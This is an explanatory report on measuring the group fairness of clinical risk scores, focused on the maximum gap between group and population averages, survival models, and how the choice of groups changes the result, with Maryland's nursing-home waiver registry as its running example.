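# Group Fairness of Predicted Risk Scores: Comparing Group Averages with the Population Average

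## Risk scores, patient groups and the main kinds of group fairness

A clinical risk score is a number from a model that estimates how likely a person is to have an event such as death or hospital admission, or how soon it will happen. Doctors use these scores to decide whom to treat, and health agencies use them to decide who goes first when care is scarce. Research on group fairness examines whether the scores put some groups, such as women or older patients, at an unjustified disadvantage. Researchers have proposed many measures of group fairness, and one of the simplest is the largest gap between any group's average score and the population average. Keya, Islam and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Equitable Allocation of Healthcare Resources with Fair Cox Models* for models that predict the time until an event, with a particular waiting list in mind.

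Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, runs a programme in Maryland that pays for help at home for a limited number of older adults and people with physical disabilities who would otherwise need a nursing home. In July 2019 the programme served 4,265 people, and more than 20,000 were on a registry, waiting for a chance to apply, according to *Home and Community-Based Options Waiver Registry* (Leeds, 2019), a report for the state's health department. The state worked through the registry in order of arrival and had reached the people who signed up in 2012.

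In October 2019 the state introduced a risk score built by the Hilltop Institute, a research organisation at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One of Keya's co-authors worked at the institute. According to the Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Report Informs Maryland’s Deliberations to Increase State Funding*, the model predicts a person's risk of avoidable admission to a nursing home from demographics, clinical condition, ability to manage daily life and past use of health services. The state reserves 80% of openings for the people with the highest scores and fills the other 20% first come, first served. People with lower scores can face a long wait. The registry had 23,461 people in June 2025, and 700 invitations go out each month, according to the Maryland Department of Health's *End the Wait Initiatives* (2026). At that rate, it would take nearly three years to reach the end of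 the list even if nobody new joined.

People can reasonably disagree about whether this score is fair to groups because they may be judging different properties of it. Leeds names age as one of the characteristics associated with higher risk, along with chronic illness and too little support from family and friends, so older people will tend to rank higher on the list. A disabled 50-year-old might call that unfair. The state could reply that older people do enter nursing homes more often, and that the score is meant to reach people before they go in. Someone else might not care about averages and want to know whether the model overlooks a larger share of the women than of the men who end up in a nursing home.

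### What the number stands for

Hilltop describes its score as a risk, and Keya and colleagues as a function of the predicted time to admission, which can be quite a different kind of number.

A fixed-horizon probability is the chance that an event happens before a set time. For example, SCORE2, which European doctors use, gives a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Most models of nursing-home admission also predict this kind of probability. The systematic review *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults* covers nine models, seven of which use logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, over periods between one month and one year.

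A survival model instead predicts the whole course of the risk over time. How much the horizon matters is plain from *Predictors of nursing home admission in the older population in Belgium*, a study that followed 1,930 people aged 65 or over. Their risk of entering a nursing home was 1.4% after one year, 5.7% after three, and 13.1% by the end of the study, when the median follow-up was a little over five years. (The researchers also had to allow for death as a competing event, since 268 people died without ever entering a home and only 226 entered one.)

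Some scores combine two such predictions. Since March 2018 the United Kingdom has used a Transplant Benefit Score to help offer many donor livers to named patients, and the scheme was still running in October 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. As *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains, the score uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor to predict the net survival benefit, which is the patient's expected survival with the transplant minus their expected survival without it.

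### The minimum on survival models

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which the event happens at time t among people who have not yet had it. Each determines the other, because S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up from time zero to t. If the hazard stays at 0.1 a year, the chance of going five years without the event is exp(−0.5), or about 61%.

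The data for such models are censored, which means that for some patients follow-up ends before the event and only a minimum time to the event is on record. For example, one of the datasets on which Keya and colleagues tested their method holds 7,874 patients who had a blood test for free light chains, which are fragments of antibodies. During the study 27.55% of them died. The researchers know only that the others were still alive at their last contact. Dropping the censored patients would leave a dataset in which everyone had died, so survival models keep them and use their minimum times.

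That requires assuming that, among people with the same features, the time at which follow-up ends is independent of the time of the event, as Hu and Chen (2024) explain in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The assumption fails if, for example, an old man moves to another state to live with his daughter just when he would otherwise have needed a nursing home.

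The most widely used survival model is the Cox proportional hazards model of 1972. It splits the hazard of a person with features x into two factors:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(β·x)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) changes over time and is the same for everyone. The other factor, the partial hazard exp(β·x), depends on the person and does not change over time. The vector β holds the learned weight for each feature. A weight of 0.7 on living alone roughly doubles the hazard, because exp(0.7) is about 2. Newer versions replace the weighted sum β·x with a neural network.

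The method can learn the weights without the baseline. At each event, it divides the partial hazard of the person who had the event by the sum of the partial hazards of everyone still at risk. If three people were at risk, with partial hazards 1, 1 and 2, the model gives a probability of 2/4 that the event happens to the third. The method chooses the weights that make the observed events as probable as possible by this measure. Censored people contribute by counting among those at risk until their follow-up ends.

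To turn a partial hazard into a probability, the modeller must also estimate the baseline survival and raise it to the power of the partial hazard. Suppose 90% of people with a partial hazard of 1 get through the first year without the event. With a partial hazard of 2, 0.9² or 81% do, so the one-year risk rises from 10% to 19%. With a partial hazard of 4, the risk is about 34%. The choice of scale doesn't affect how people are ranked, since a higher partial hazard always means a higher risk at every horizon. It does affect averages, and the literature varies in which scale it uses. Hu and Chen describe the logarithm of the partial hazard, β·x, as a risk score, while Keya and colleagues average the partial hazard itself.

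### Ranking and calibration

Before comparing groups, we need to know what makes a score good for anybody. For example, a registry might have 100 people, 20 of whom enter a nursing home within a year. Model A gives everyone a risk of 20%. Model B gives a risk of 60% to 20 people, of whom 12 enter a home, and 10% to the other 80, of whom 8 do. Model C halves model B's predictions.

| Model | Predicted risk | Concordance index | Calibrated? | Brier score |
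|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% for all 100 | 0.50 | yes | 0.16 |
| B | 60% for 20 people, 10% for 80 | 0.75 | yes | 0.12 |
| C | 30% for 20 people, 5% for 80 | 0.75 | no | 0.14 |

The concordance index measures discrimination, which is how well the model separates people at high risk from people at low risk. It is the share of comparable pairs that the model ranks in the right order, with ties counting half. If one person enters a home after one year and another after three, the pair is in the right order when the first has the higher score. Some pairs can't be compared because of censoring. If a woman left the study after two years and a man entered a home after four, nobody can tell who would have entered first. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Because the index depends only on the order of the scores, models B and C get the same value, and Keya and colleagues consider the index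 highly relevant to waiting lists.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) explain to clinicians that when a well-calibrated model predicts a 30% risk, the event should follow about 30% of the time. Model C is poorly calibrated, because 12 of the 20 people it gives a 30% risk go in. Model A is well calibrated, though it is useless for deciding whom to invite.

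The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 80% for somebody who does enter a home adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, to the sum. Lower scores are better. Poor ranking and poor calibration both raise the score, so model B has the lowest score of the three. For censored data, the calculation gives extra weight to some of the people with known outcomes to make up for those whose outcomes are missing.

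### Three families of group criteria

Most group criteria concern some relation between the score s, a person's group a and the outcome y. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names for the three families of criteria: independence, separation and sufficiency.

Independence, also called demographic parity, means that the score has the same distribution in every group, regardless of people's outcomes: P(s | a) = P(s). In Maryland, the same share of old and young people would score above any cut-off, so each age group would get score-based invitations in proportion to its numbers on the registry. The argument for independence is that the records can't be trusted. Keya and colleagues argue that unfair social processes have shaped the data, and that a model will repeat this unfairness unless it accounts for it.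 Chakradeo and colleagues describe an American algorithm that used past health costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less was spent on them, and the algorithm rated them healthier than White patients with the same conditions. Checking the scores against recorded costs would not have revealed this, because the costs reflected the same unequal access.

Hu and Chen object that age predicts many health outcomes very well, so asking for similar predictions in two age groups often does not make sense in medicine. They would rather the model be equally accurate in both groups.

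Separation requires the score to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome, or P(s | y, a) = P(s | y). Among people who entered a nursing home, women's and men's scores should have the same distribution, and the same should hold among those who stayed at home. With a cut-off, separation means equal error rates. If the score flags 60% of the women who later enter a nursing home, it must also flag 60% of the men who do, and it must flag equal shares of the women and men who never enter one. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that applies only to people who had the event. All of these checks are harder with survival data because the outcomes of censored people are unknown.

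Sufficiency compares people with the same score: P(y | s, a) = P(y | s). Among those with a score of 30%, the event should be equally frequent in every group. This is close to calibration within each group, but Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, note that the two are not equivalent. If the event occurs in 20% of both the women and the men with a score of 30%, sufficiency holds but calibration fails. Calibration can also fail differently in different groups. Chakradeo and colleagues report that the Framingham Offspring score for type 2 diabetes gave risks that were too high for non-Hispanic White patients and too low for non-Hispanic Black patients. Black patients were therefore at higher risk than White patients with the same score, and a doctor using one cut-off for both groups would have treated too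 few Black patients.

In general, no score can satisfy all three criteria when groups differ in how often the event happens, so somebody has to choose. There is a little evidence on what the public would pick. Telukunta and colleagues showed 83 paid online participants ten tables of kidney offers. Each table listed ten possible recipients, with their predicted wait until the next good offer and their predicted chance of dying before it comes. Both predictions came from a tool that American transplant surgeons use, which takes the chance of dying from a Cox model. The participants rated how fair the tool was between older and younger recipients, women and men, and Black recipients and others. The researchers inferred from the ratings that participants strongly preferred separation and sufficiency to independence, and considered the tool fair by gender and race but unfair by age. This evidence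 is weak because the participants were mostly young, nobody asked them directly about the criteria, and the study's outcome was the surgeon's decision to transplant. Separation here therefore meant agreement with surgeons and did not involve who died.

### Where the average-based measure belongs

Keya and colleagues introduce their group measure through demographic parity. This report calls it the maximum group deviation. It does not use observed outcomes, so it belongs to the independence family, but it is a weak form of independence because it compares only averages.

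For demographic parity, Pfohl and colleagues define one metric on whole distributions of predictions and another on the means alone. The two can give different results. For example, every patient at one clinic might have a predicted risk of 20%, while at another clinic half the patients have a risk of 0% and half a risk of 40%. The difference in means is zero. For whole distributions, Pfohl and colleagues use the earth mover's distance, which is the average amount by which scores must shift to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 20 percentage points. A programme that invites everyone with a risk above 30% would invite half the patients at the second clinic and none at the first.

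## How the maximum group deviation is defined and computed

Keya and colleagues did not think one definition of fairness could satisfy everyone with a stake in health care, so they offered three for survival models. The group version is the maximum group deviation. The individual version compares pairs of people and penalises a difference in their scores when it is larger than the difference in their features. The intersectional version compares groups formed from several attributes at once, such as men over 70 and women in their twenties.

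They defined this measure on the partial hazard. For each group a, they took the expected partial hazard of its members:

h̄(a) = E[exp(β·x) | a]

The measure is the largest distance between any group's expected partial hazard and that of the population:

F_G = max over groups a of |h̄(a) − E[exp(β·x)]|

They estimated the expectations by averaging over the people in their data.

Hu and Chen (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Analysis*, wrote these averages out for a test set, and they gave the same formula again in 2024. For any score s it is:

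F_G = max over groups g of |s̄_g − s̄|

Here s̄_g is the average score in group g, and s̄ is the average score of everyone in the test set. The groups must form a partition, so that each person counts once. F_G is zero when all the group averages are equal.

For survival models that have no partial hazard, Hu and Chen average the predicted probability of surviving beyond a time t, which gives a separate value F_G(t) for each time. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, apply this version to predictions of death for 481 heart attack patients and of job departure for 1,129 employees, both grouped by gender. When they adjust a model for fairness, they add up F_G(t) over the whole follow-up period to get one number.

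The maximum group deviation is the same whether the averages are of survival probabilities or of risks. The risk of an event by time t is one minus the probability of surviving beyond t, so switching between them only reverses the sign of each deviation, and the formula uses only the size of each deviation.

### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts the one-year risk of entering a nursing home for 1,000 people in three groups.

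| Group | People | Group average | Sum of scores | Deviation from overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.10 | 50 | −0.036 |
| B | 300 | 0.14 | 42 | +0.004 |
| C | 200 | 0.22 | 44 | +0.084 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.136 | 136 | |

The scores add up to 136, so the overall average is 136/1,000, or 0.136. Subtracting it from each group average gives the last column. Group C has the largest absolute deviation, so F_G is 0.084. The average predicted risk in group C is 8.4 percentage points above the average for the whole test set.

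A common mistake is to average the three group averages, which gives 0.153 and a maximum group deviation of 0.067. This weights groups A and C equally, even though C has fewer than half as many people as A.

The smallest group set the result because deviations multiplied by group sizes always sum to zero. Group A's 500 people are on average 0.036 below the overall average, a total of 18, and groups B and C are above it by totals of 1.2 and 16.8, which also add up to 18. A small group that differs from the rest must therefore have a large deviation to balance the small deviations of many people. With three or more groups, however, the smallest doesn't always have the largest deviation. If groups B and C swapped averages, B would set the result, at 0.076.

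F_G leaves out the direction of the difference and the deviations of all groups except the one furthest from the overall average. It would also be 0.084 if group C were that far below the overall average. The direction matters because a high score on Maryland's registry gets a person help sooner, while a high reoffending score in court may keep a person in jail. As an example of the second omission, if group A's average were 0.136 and group B's were 0.08, the overall average would still be 0.136 and F_G would still be 0.084, but group B's deviation would have gone from almost zero to −0.056. Publishing the group averages with F_G easily avoids both problems.

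Many fairness measures follow these two steps, computing one number for each group and then summarizing how much those numbers vary. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) calls such summaries meta-metrics and studies them for measures of model performance. The maximum is one possible summary. Another is the average of the absolute deviations, which is 0.041 for the three deviations in the table, about half of F_G.

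### The formula for two groups

With two groups the measure has a simple form. Let one group make up a share p of the test set and have the average a, and let the other make up 1 − p and have the average b. The overall average is then:

s̄ = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Subtracting this from each group average gives:

a − s̄ = (1 − p)·(a − b)

b − s̄ = −p·(a − b)

So each group's deviation is the gap between the two averages multiplied by the other group's share. The smaller group has the larger deviation because the other group's share is larger. Therefore:

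F_G = (share of the larger group) × |a − b|

Suppose two groups have average scores of 0.10 and 0.20. In a test set split 50/50, the overall average is 0.15, both groups are 0.05 away from it, and F_G is 0.05. If 90% of the people are instead in the group averaging 0.10, the overall average is 0.11. The large group is 0.01 away from it and the small group is 0.09 away, so F_G is 0.09. F_G nearly doubles even though the group averages are the same in both test sets.

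Two hospitals that use the same model can get different values of F_G solely because one has fewer patients from the minority group. An auditor who allowed deviations of up to 0.06 could therefore pass one hospital and fail the other.

It also matters when comparing attributes at one place. In the American transplant records for 2021 and 2022 that Telukunta and colleagues used, 54% of the people were 50 or younger, 64% were men and 72% were not Black. If the model's averages differed by 0.10 between the two groups for each attribute, F_G would be 0.054 for age, 0.064 for gender and 0.072 for race, so the race result would look worst even though the gaps were identical.

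With two groups the remedy is to divide F_G by the larger group's share, which recovers the gap.

### Bounds for any number of groups

With more groups there is no such shortcut, but F_G still has limits. Call the lowest group average L and the highest H, so that the range is H − L. The overall average is a weighted average of the group averages, so it lies between L and H. The group furthest from it must be the one with the lowest average or the one with the highest. Their two distances, s̄ − L and H − s̄, add up to the range, so the larger of them is at least half the range and cannot be more than the whole:

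(H − L)/2 ≤ F_G ≤ H − L

In the example with three groups, the range is 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12, so F_G must lie between 0.06 and 0.12, and its value is 0.084. F_G equals half the range when the overall average is midway between the extremes. It comes close to the full range when nearly everyone belongs to the group at one extreme, as when a model gives very different scores to a tiny minority.

The bounds also limit the range when only F_G is known. If F_G is 0.084, the averages of the two most distant groups differ by at least 0.084 and at most 0.168. This interval is wide enough that two models can rank differently by F_G and by the range, even on the same test set. Suppose a second model gives groups A, B and C averages of 0.14, 0.07 and 0.21, with an overall average of 0.133. Its F_G is 0.077, which is better than the first model's 0.084, but its range is 0.14, which is worse than the first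 model's 0.12. With only two groups this can't happen on one test set, because F_G is then the range multiplied by the larger group's share, which is the same for both models.

### Pairwise gaps and ratios

The range H − L is itself a fairness measure, usually called the pairwise gap because it is the largest difference between the averages of any two groups. Zhao and Ng use it for yes-or-no predictions. It doesn't depend on group sizes, so it suits comparisons between hospitals better than F_G does. F_G measures how far a group is from the average person the programme serves, and would be the natural choice when there are many groups and no obvious pair to compare.

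The intersectional measure of Keya and colleagues is based on ratios. It divides one group's average partial hazard by another's, takes the logarithm, and finds the largest absolute value over all pairs of groups. Applied to the risks in the three-group example, the largest ratio is 0.22/0.10, or 2.2, and its logarithm is 0.79.

Gaps and ratios can give different impressions of which difference is serious. Averages of 0.01 and 0.03 have a gap of 0.02, and so do averages of 0.50 and 0.52, but the ratios are 3 and 1.04. The gap is the better guide to how many more nursing-home places the second group will need, since it comes to 20 extra expected admissions per 1,000 people in both cases. The ratio is more informative when the event is rare and the question is whether the model predicts a much higher risk for one group than for another. However, the ratio can change greatly if it is computed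 from the probability of avoiding the event instead of the risk. Average risks of 0.01 and 0.03 correspond to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, whose ratio is only 1.02, while the gap is still 0.02.

### Equal averages and a treatment threshold

F_G, the pairwise gap and the ratio are all computed from averages, so they miss differences like the one between the two clinics in the earlier example. Suppose everyone in one group has a predicted risk of 0.10, while in the other group half have a risk of 0.01 and half have a risk of 0.19. Both groups average 0.10, so F_G is zero whatever their sizes. But doctors who treat everyone with a risk above 0.15 would treat nobody in the first group and half of the second.

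Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reverses the advantage, because doctors then treat everyone in the first group and still only half of the second. The group averages are equal even so, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. For scores between 0 and 1, a group's average score equals the share of its members above a threshold, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. The difference between two group averages is therefore the average difference in treated shares. Here the first group's share is 50 percentage points higher at thresholds between 0.01 and 0.10, and the second group's is 50 points higher between 0.10 and 0.19. The two intervals are equally wide, so the average difference is zero.

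Whether this is a problem depends on how people use the score. If a programme gave out hours of home care in proportion to predicted risk, equal averages would mean equal hours per person in each group, and F_G would measure the right thing. Most programmes with limited places use a cut-off, and then the share of each group above it matters more. Zhao and Ng's procedure has a similar mismatch. For yes-or-no predictions, they train their method to shrink the gap in average predicted probability but judge the results by the gap in the share of people who get a positive prediction.

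Measures that compare whole distributions avoid the cancelling. In *Error Parity Fairness*, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) criticise a criterion of equal mean predictions, proposed by Calders and colleagues, because it does not account for differences in the shape of the distributions. They contrast it with a method by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the shares of two sets of people who score at or below the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the overall distribution, just as F_G compares each group average with the overall average, so the distances again depend on group sizes. For two groups of equal size, each group's distance from the overall distribution is half the distance between the groups.

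Other researchers use different distances. For numerical predictions, Zhao and Ng take the absolute gap in the shares above a threshold and average it over thresholds at every percentile of the predictions, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel. Telukunta and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. It becomes infinite if one group has scores in a region where the other has none, as in the example above. They avoid this by fitting a smooth curve, the Weibull distribution, to the predictions and computing the divergence from its parameters, so their result depends on how well the curve fits.

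These measures also have faults, as a second example shows. Both test sets below have two groups of 500 people. In the first set, everyone in one group has a risk of 0.10 and everyone in the other has a risk of 0.12. The second set is the one with equal averages.

| Measure | 0.10 against 0.12 | 0.10 against half 0.01, half 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum group deviation | 0.01 | 0 |
| Pairwise gap | 0.02 | 0 |
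| Ratio of averages | 1.2 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the groups | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gap in shares, averaged over percentiles (Zhao and Ng) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Gap in shares above 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is at its maximum in the first test set, where the groups differ by two percentage points and nobody reaches the threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a small shift counts as much as a large one. Zhao and Ng's measure also ranks the first set as worse, for the same reason. The earth mover's distance accounts for the size of the shift and ranks the second set as worse, which matches the treatment decisions.

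Gursoy and Kakadiaris add that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is not very sensitive to differences in the tails of a distribution, and they chose another test for their own work. The cut-off for a scarce treatment usually lies in the tail. If 2% of one group and 6% of another are above the cut-off, the second group gets three times as many places per head, but the difference between their cumulative distributions at that point is only 0.04. When a programme has a fixed cut-off, the simplest course is to report the share of each group above it alongside F_G.

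### Computing it before any event occurs

Computing F_G requires only each person's score and group, so Maryland could do it today for everyone on its registry, including people who signed up yesterday, and censoring would not complicate the calculation. Checking the predictions against outcomes takes much longer. At the first-year admission rate in the Belgian study, a group of 200 would have about three admissions after a year.

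The disadvantage is that F_G ignores outcomes, which Hu and Chen call a major limitation. In the three-group example, F_G would be 0.084 whether members of group C entered nursing homes twice as often as members of group A or half as often. A model that gave all 1,000 people a risk of 0.136 would have a perfect F_G of 0. Hu and Chen still reported F_G among their main results in 2022, but in the 2024 version they moved it to an appendix and used measures based on outcomes in the main text.

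## How the division into groups changes the result

Calculating F_G requires dividing the test set into groups. Whoever does this must choose which attributes to use, where to split age bands, and what to do about people whose race is missing from the records. These choices can move F_G from zero to a large value without any change to the model or its scores.

### What a partition guarantees

The formula given by Hu and Chen requires a partition, which means that nobody belongs to two groups and everybody belongs to one. Under these conditions the group totals add up. Multiplying a group's average by its size n_g gives the sum of its members' scores, and if each of the n people appears in exactly one group, these sums add up to n·s̄, the total for the test set. Therefore:

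Σ n_g · (s̄_g − s̄) = n·s̄ − n·s̄ = 0

So if one group is above the overall average, another must be below it.

When groups overlap, all of them can have averages above the population average. Suppose a registry holds 300 people, of whom 200 are over 65, 200 live alone, and 100 are in both groups. Those 100 have a predicted risk of 0.40 and everyone else has 0.10. The population average is 0.20, and both groups average 0.25. Dividing the registry instead into people who are only over 65, people who only live alone, and people in both groups gives deviations of −0.10, −0.10 and +0.20. F_G is then 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the overlapping groups.

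Leaving people out can hide a difference completely. Suppose 20% of patients have no recorded race and an average score of 0.30, while every recorded racial group averages 0.10. If the analyst drops the patients with no recorded race, the overall average is 0.10 and F_G is 0. If the analyst keeps them as a separate group, the overall average is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14, and F_G is 0.16. If the analyst mistakenly includes them in the overall average but doesn't assign them to a group, F_G is 0.04, even though the recorded groups have identical averages.

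The 0.16 shows that patients without a recorded race get much higher scores than the rest, and it should not be read as a racial disparity. Suppose there are two recorded groups of equal size, and every patient without a recorded race belongs to one of them and scores 0.30. Filling in the missing entries would reduce F_G to 0 if these patients were split evenly between the two groups, and to 0.04 if they all belonged to the same one. Their higher scores are still worth knowing about, for example because they may be emergency patients whom nobody had time to ask.

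People who report several races raise the opposite problem, because they fit more than one group. Suppose that among 1,000 people, 600 report only that they are White and average 0.10, 300 report only that they are Black and average 0.20, and 100 report both and average 0.30. The overall average is 0.15. An analyst could treat the 100 in at least five ways:

| Treatment of the 100 people | Group averages | F_G |
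|---|---|---|
| A third group of their own | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.150 |
| Count them in both groups | 0.129, 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Count them as Black | 0.10, 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Count them as White | 0.129, 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Count half of each person in each group | 0.115, 0.214 | 0.064 |

The largest result is three times the smallest. If the 100 people who belong to both groups are counted in each, the groups overlap and the size-weighted deviations no longer sum to zero. Counting each person as half a member of each group restores the zero sum but hides that these people have the highest scores of all. Putting them in a separate group shows this, but the same approach can produce many small groups, since five racial categories allow 31 combinations. Keya and colleagues avoided the question in one dataset, which covers 10,314 people whom COMPAS, an American court tool, had assessed for the risk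 of reoffending. They coded race as either White or African-American, which leaves no category for people who are both or neither.

### Merging groups can never raise the measure

For partitions of the same test set, there is a simple rule about fine and coarse divisions. Take two groups with n₁ and n₂ members and deviations d₁ and d₂ from the overall average. Merging them leaves the overall average unchanged, because every person still counts once. The merged group's deviation is:

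d = (n₁·d₁ + n₂·d₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

This is a weighted average of d₁ and d₂, so it lies between them, and its absolute value can't exceed the larger of |d₁| and |d₂|. The other groups' deviations don't change. The maximum therefore can't rise, and neither can F_G.

Splitting a group can never lower F_G. If the analyst splits the group that sets the maximum and the two parts have different averages, F_G must rise, because one part will be further from the population average than the whole group was.

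If everyone is in one group, F_G is zero for any model. If each person is a separate group, F_G is the largest distance between any individual score and the overall average, which is zero only for a model that gives everybody the same score. Every other partition gives a value between these two, so F_G is hard to interpret without knowing which groups were used.

Merging groups can change F_G substantially. In the three-group example, group A averaged 0.10, group C averaged 0.22 and F_G was 0.084. If a hospital reported A and C as one group, the merged average would be 94/700, or 0.134, and F_G would fall to 0.004. An auditor could guard against this by setting the groups before anyone sees the scores.

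Other summaries of the deviations don't all follow the same rule. In that example, merging groups A and B raises the average absolute deviation from 0.041 to 0.053, because B's deviation of nearly zero no longer counts towards the average. Pfohl and colleagues add up the squares of the groups' deviations. Merging groups can't raise this sum either, but splitting a group can raise it even when the parts have the same average. Splitting group C into two halves with the same average leaves F_G at 0.084 but nearly doubles the sum of squares, from 0.0084 to 0.0154, because C's deviation now counts twice.

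### Where to cut a continuous attribute

Race and sex usually come in categories, but age has to be divided into bins, and Hu and Chen note that the best way to do this may not be obvious. A hypothetical registry has equal numbers of people at every age from 50 to 90, and a model's predicted risk rises linearly from 0.05 at age 50 to 0.45 at age 90, or one percentage point a year. The average predicted risk is 0.25, the risk at age 70.

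| Division | Lowest group average | Highest group average | F_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One cut, at 70 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| One cut, at 65 | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.125 |
| Ten-year bands | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Five-year bands | 0.075 | 0.425 | 0.175 |
| One group per person | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

For equal bands of w years, F_G is 0.20 − 0.005·w, so halving the width of the bands halves the gap between F_G and 0.20. The merging rule explains part of this order. Each side of the cut at 70 is made up of two ten-year bands, so that cut couldn't have given a higher value than the ten-year bands did. The rule doesn't cover the cut at 65, which runs through the middle of a ten-year band. Neither that division nor the ten-year bands can be formed by merging groups of the other, so either could have given the higher value.

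Moving a single cut changes F_G because it changes the relative sizes of the two groups. The gap between their averages is 0.20 wherever the cut falls, because risk rises linearly with age and the ages are evenly spread, but the smaller group always has the larger deviation from the population average. A cut at 70 gives two groups of equal size, while a cut at 65 puts only 37.5% of the people in the younger group. A cut at 80 would give an F_G of 0.15, the same as four ten-year bands.

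Researchers use many different age cutoffs. Keya and colleagues divided the patients in their blood test data at 65. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) used three age bands, 18–39, 40–59 and 60 or over. Telukunta and colleagues divided transplant candidates at 50. In the example registry, the cutoff at 65 gives 0.125. The diabetes study's bands give 0.15, because only the boundary at 60 falls inside the registry's age range. The cutoff at 50 gives 0, because it puts practically everyone in the same group.

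When a rule already depends on age, as eligibility for a benefit might, the age boundary in that rule is a natural place to divide the groups. Otherwise, an analyst can plot the average score against age, which needs only a narrow smoothing window and shows which ages the difference comes from.

### Groups defined by several attributes

Checking one attribute at a time can miss differences entirely. Suppose a test set holds equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, with these average scores:

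| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Men | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Both sexes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Women and men have the same average score, and so do younger and older people, so F_G is 0 for both sex and age. But F_G is 0.10 for the four intersectional groups. Older women score three times as high as older men on average, a difference that separate checks for sex and age miss.

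Each group based on one attribute is a merger of two of the four groups. For example, "women" combines younger and older women. By the merging rule, F_G for sex and F_G for age therefore cannot exceed F_G for the four-group partition. The four-group F_G can be large even when the values for sex and age are both small.

Keya and colleagues rely on the same fact for their intersectional log-ratio measure, F_ε, which they adapted from their own earlier metric, called differential fairness. The groups i and j are combinations of the protected attributes:

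F_ε = max over pairs i, j of |log h̄(i) − log h̄(j)|

The largest ratio in the table above is 3, so the measure would be 1.10 for the four groups and 0 for sex or age alone. Merging groups can't raise the measure, because a merged group's average always lies between the averages of its parts and so can't be a new highest or lowest value.

A Cox model trained without a fairness adjustment had an F_ε of 1.08 on Keya and colleagues' COMPAS test data, where the groups were the four combinations of race and gender. On the blood test data, with four combinations of age and gender, it had an F_ε of 2.83. The average partial hazard in the highest group was therefore about 3 times that in the lowest for reoffending, and about 17 times for death. Most of the second ratio probably reflects that people over 65 die sooner, which a doctor would want the model to predict.

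F_ε does not depend on how many people each group contains. A combination with six members can determine the result as easily as one with 600, even though an average of six scores is noisy. The number of combinations also grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial categories make 40 groups, so a test set of 1,000 people has an average of 25 per group. A combination with nobody in the test set has no average, and the analyst has to leave it out of the comparison.

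### Checking many overlapping groups

Dividing people by every combination of attributes gives only one possible list of groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, but they also define larger groups that ignore some attributes, such as women of any age or race who live alone. Each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, which makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, overlapping groups.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) took up this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their leading example, a classifier treats the two races alike and the two sexes alike, yet gives a positive result only to Black men and White women. They therefore asked for fairness across a very large class of groups, all those that a simple rule can define.

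Their criterion, written here for average scores, multiplies each group's deviation by its share of the population:

(share of group g) × |s̄_g − s̄| ≤ γ

where γ is a small tolerance. Without the share, the worst group would often be a handful of people with extreme scores. With it, a difference must affect enough people to count. The disadvantage is that a small minority can have a very unusual average and still pass. A group with 1% of the population and a deviation of 0.30 gets 0.003, while half the population with a deviation of 0.01 gets 0.005. F_G would put these two the other way round.

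The worst group can be found without checking every group. Each person has a deviation s_i − s̄, which is positive for those who score above average. The left-hand side of the criterion is the absolute value of the sum of these deviations over the group, divided by n. The worst group is therefore the one selected by the rule that makes this sum as far from zero as possible. In the table of four groups, a rule based only on sex or only on age gives a sum of zero. The rule "older women or younger men" selects everyone with an above-average score, and the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

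This is the standard machine learning task of learning a rule that separates high scorers from low scorers. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is as hard as learning from data with arbitrary errors, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. As a practical substitute, they used ordinary learning methods, which often find a bad group if one exists but can't prove that none does.

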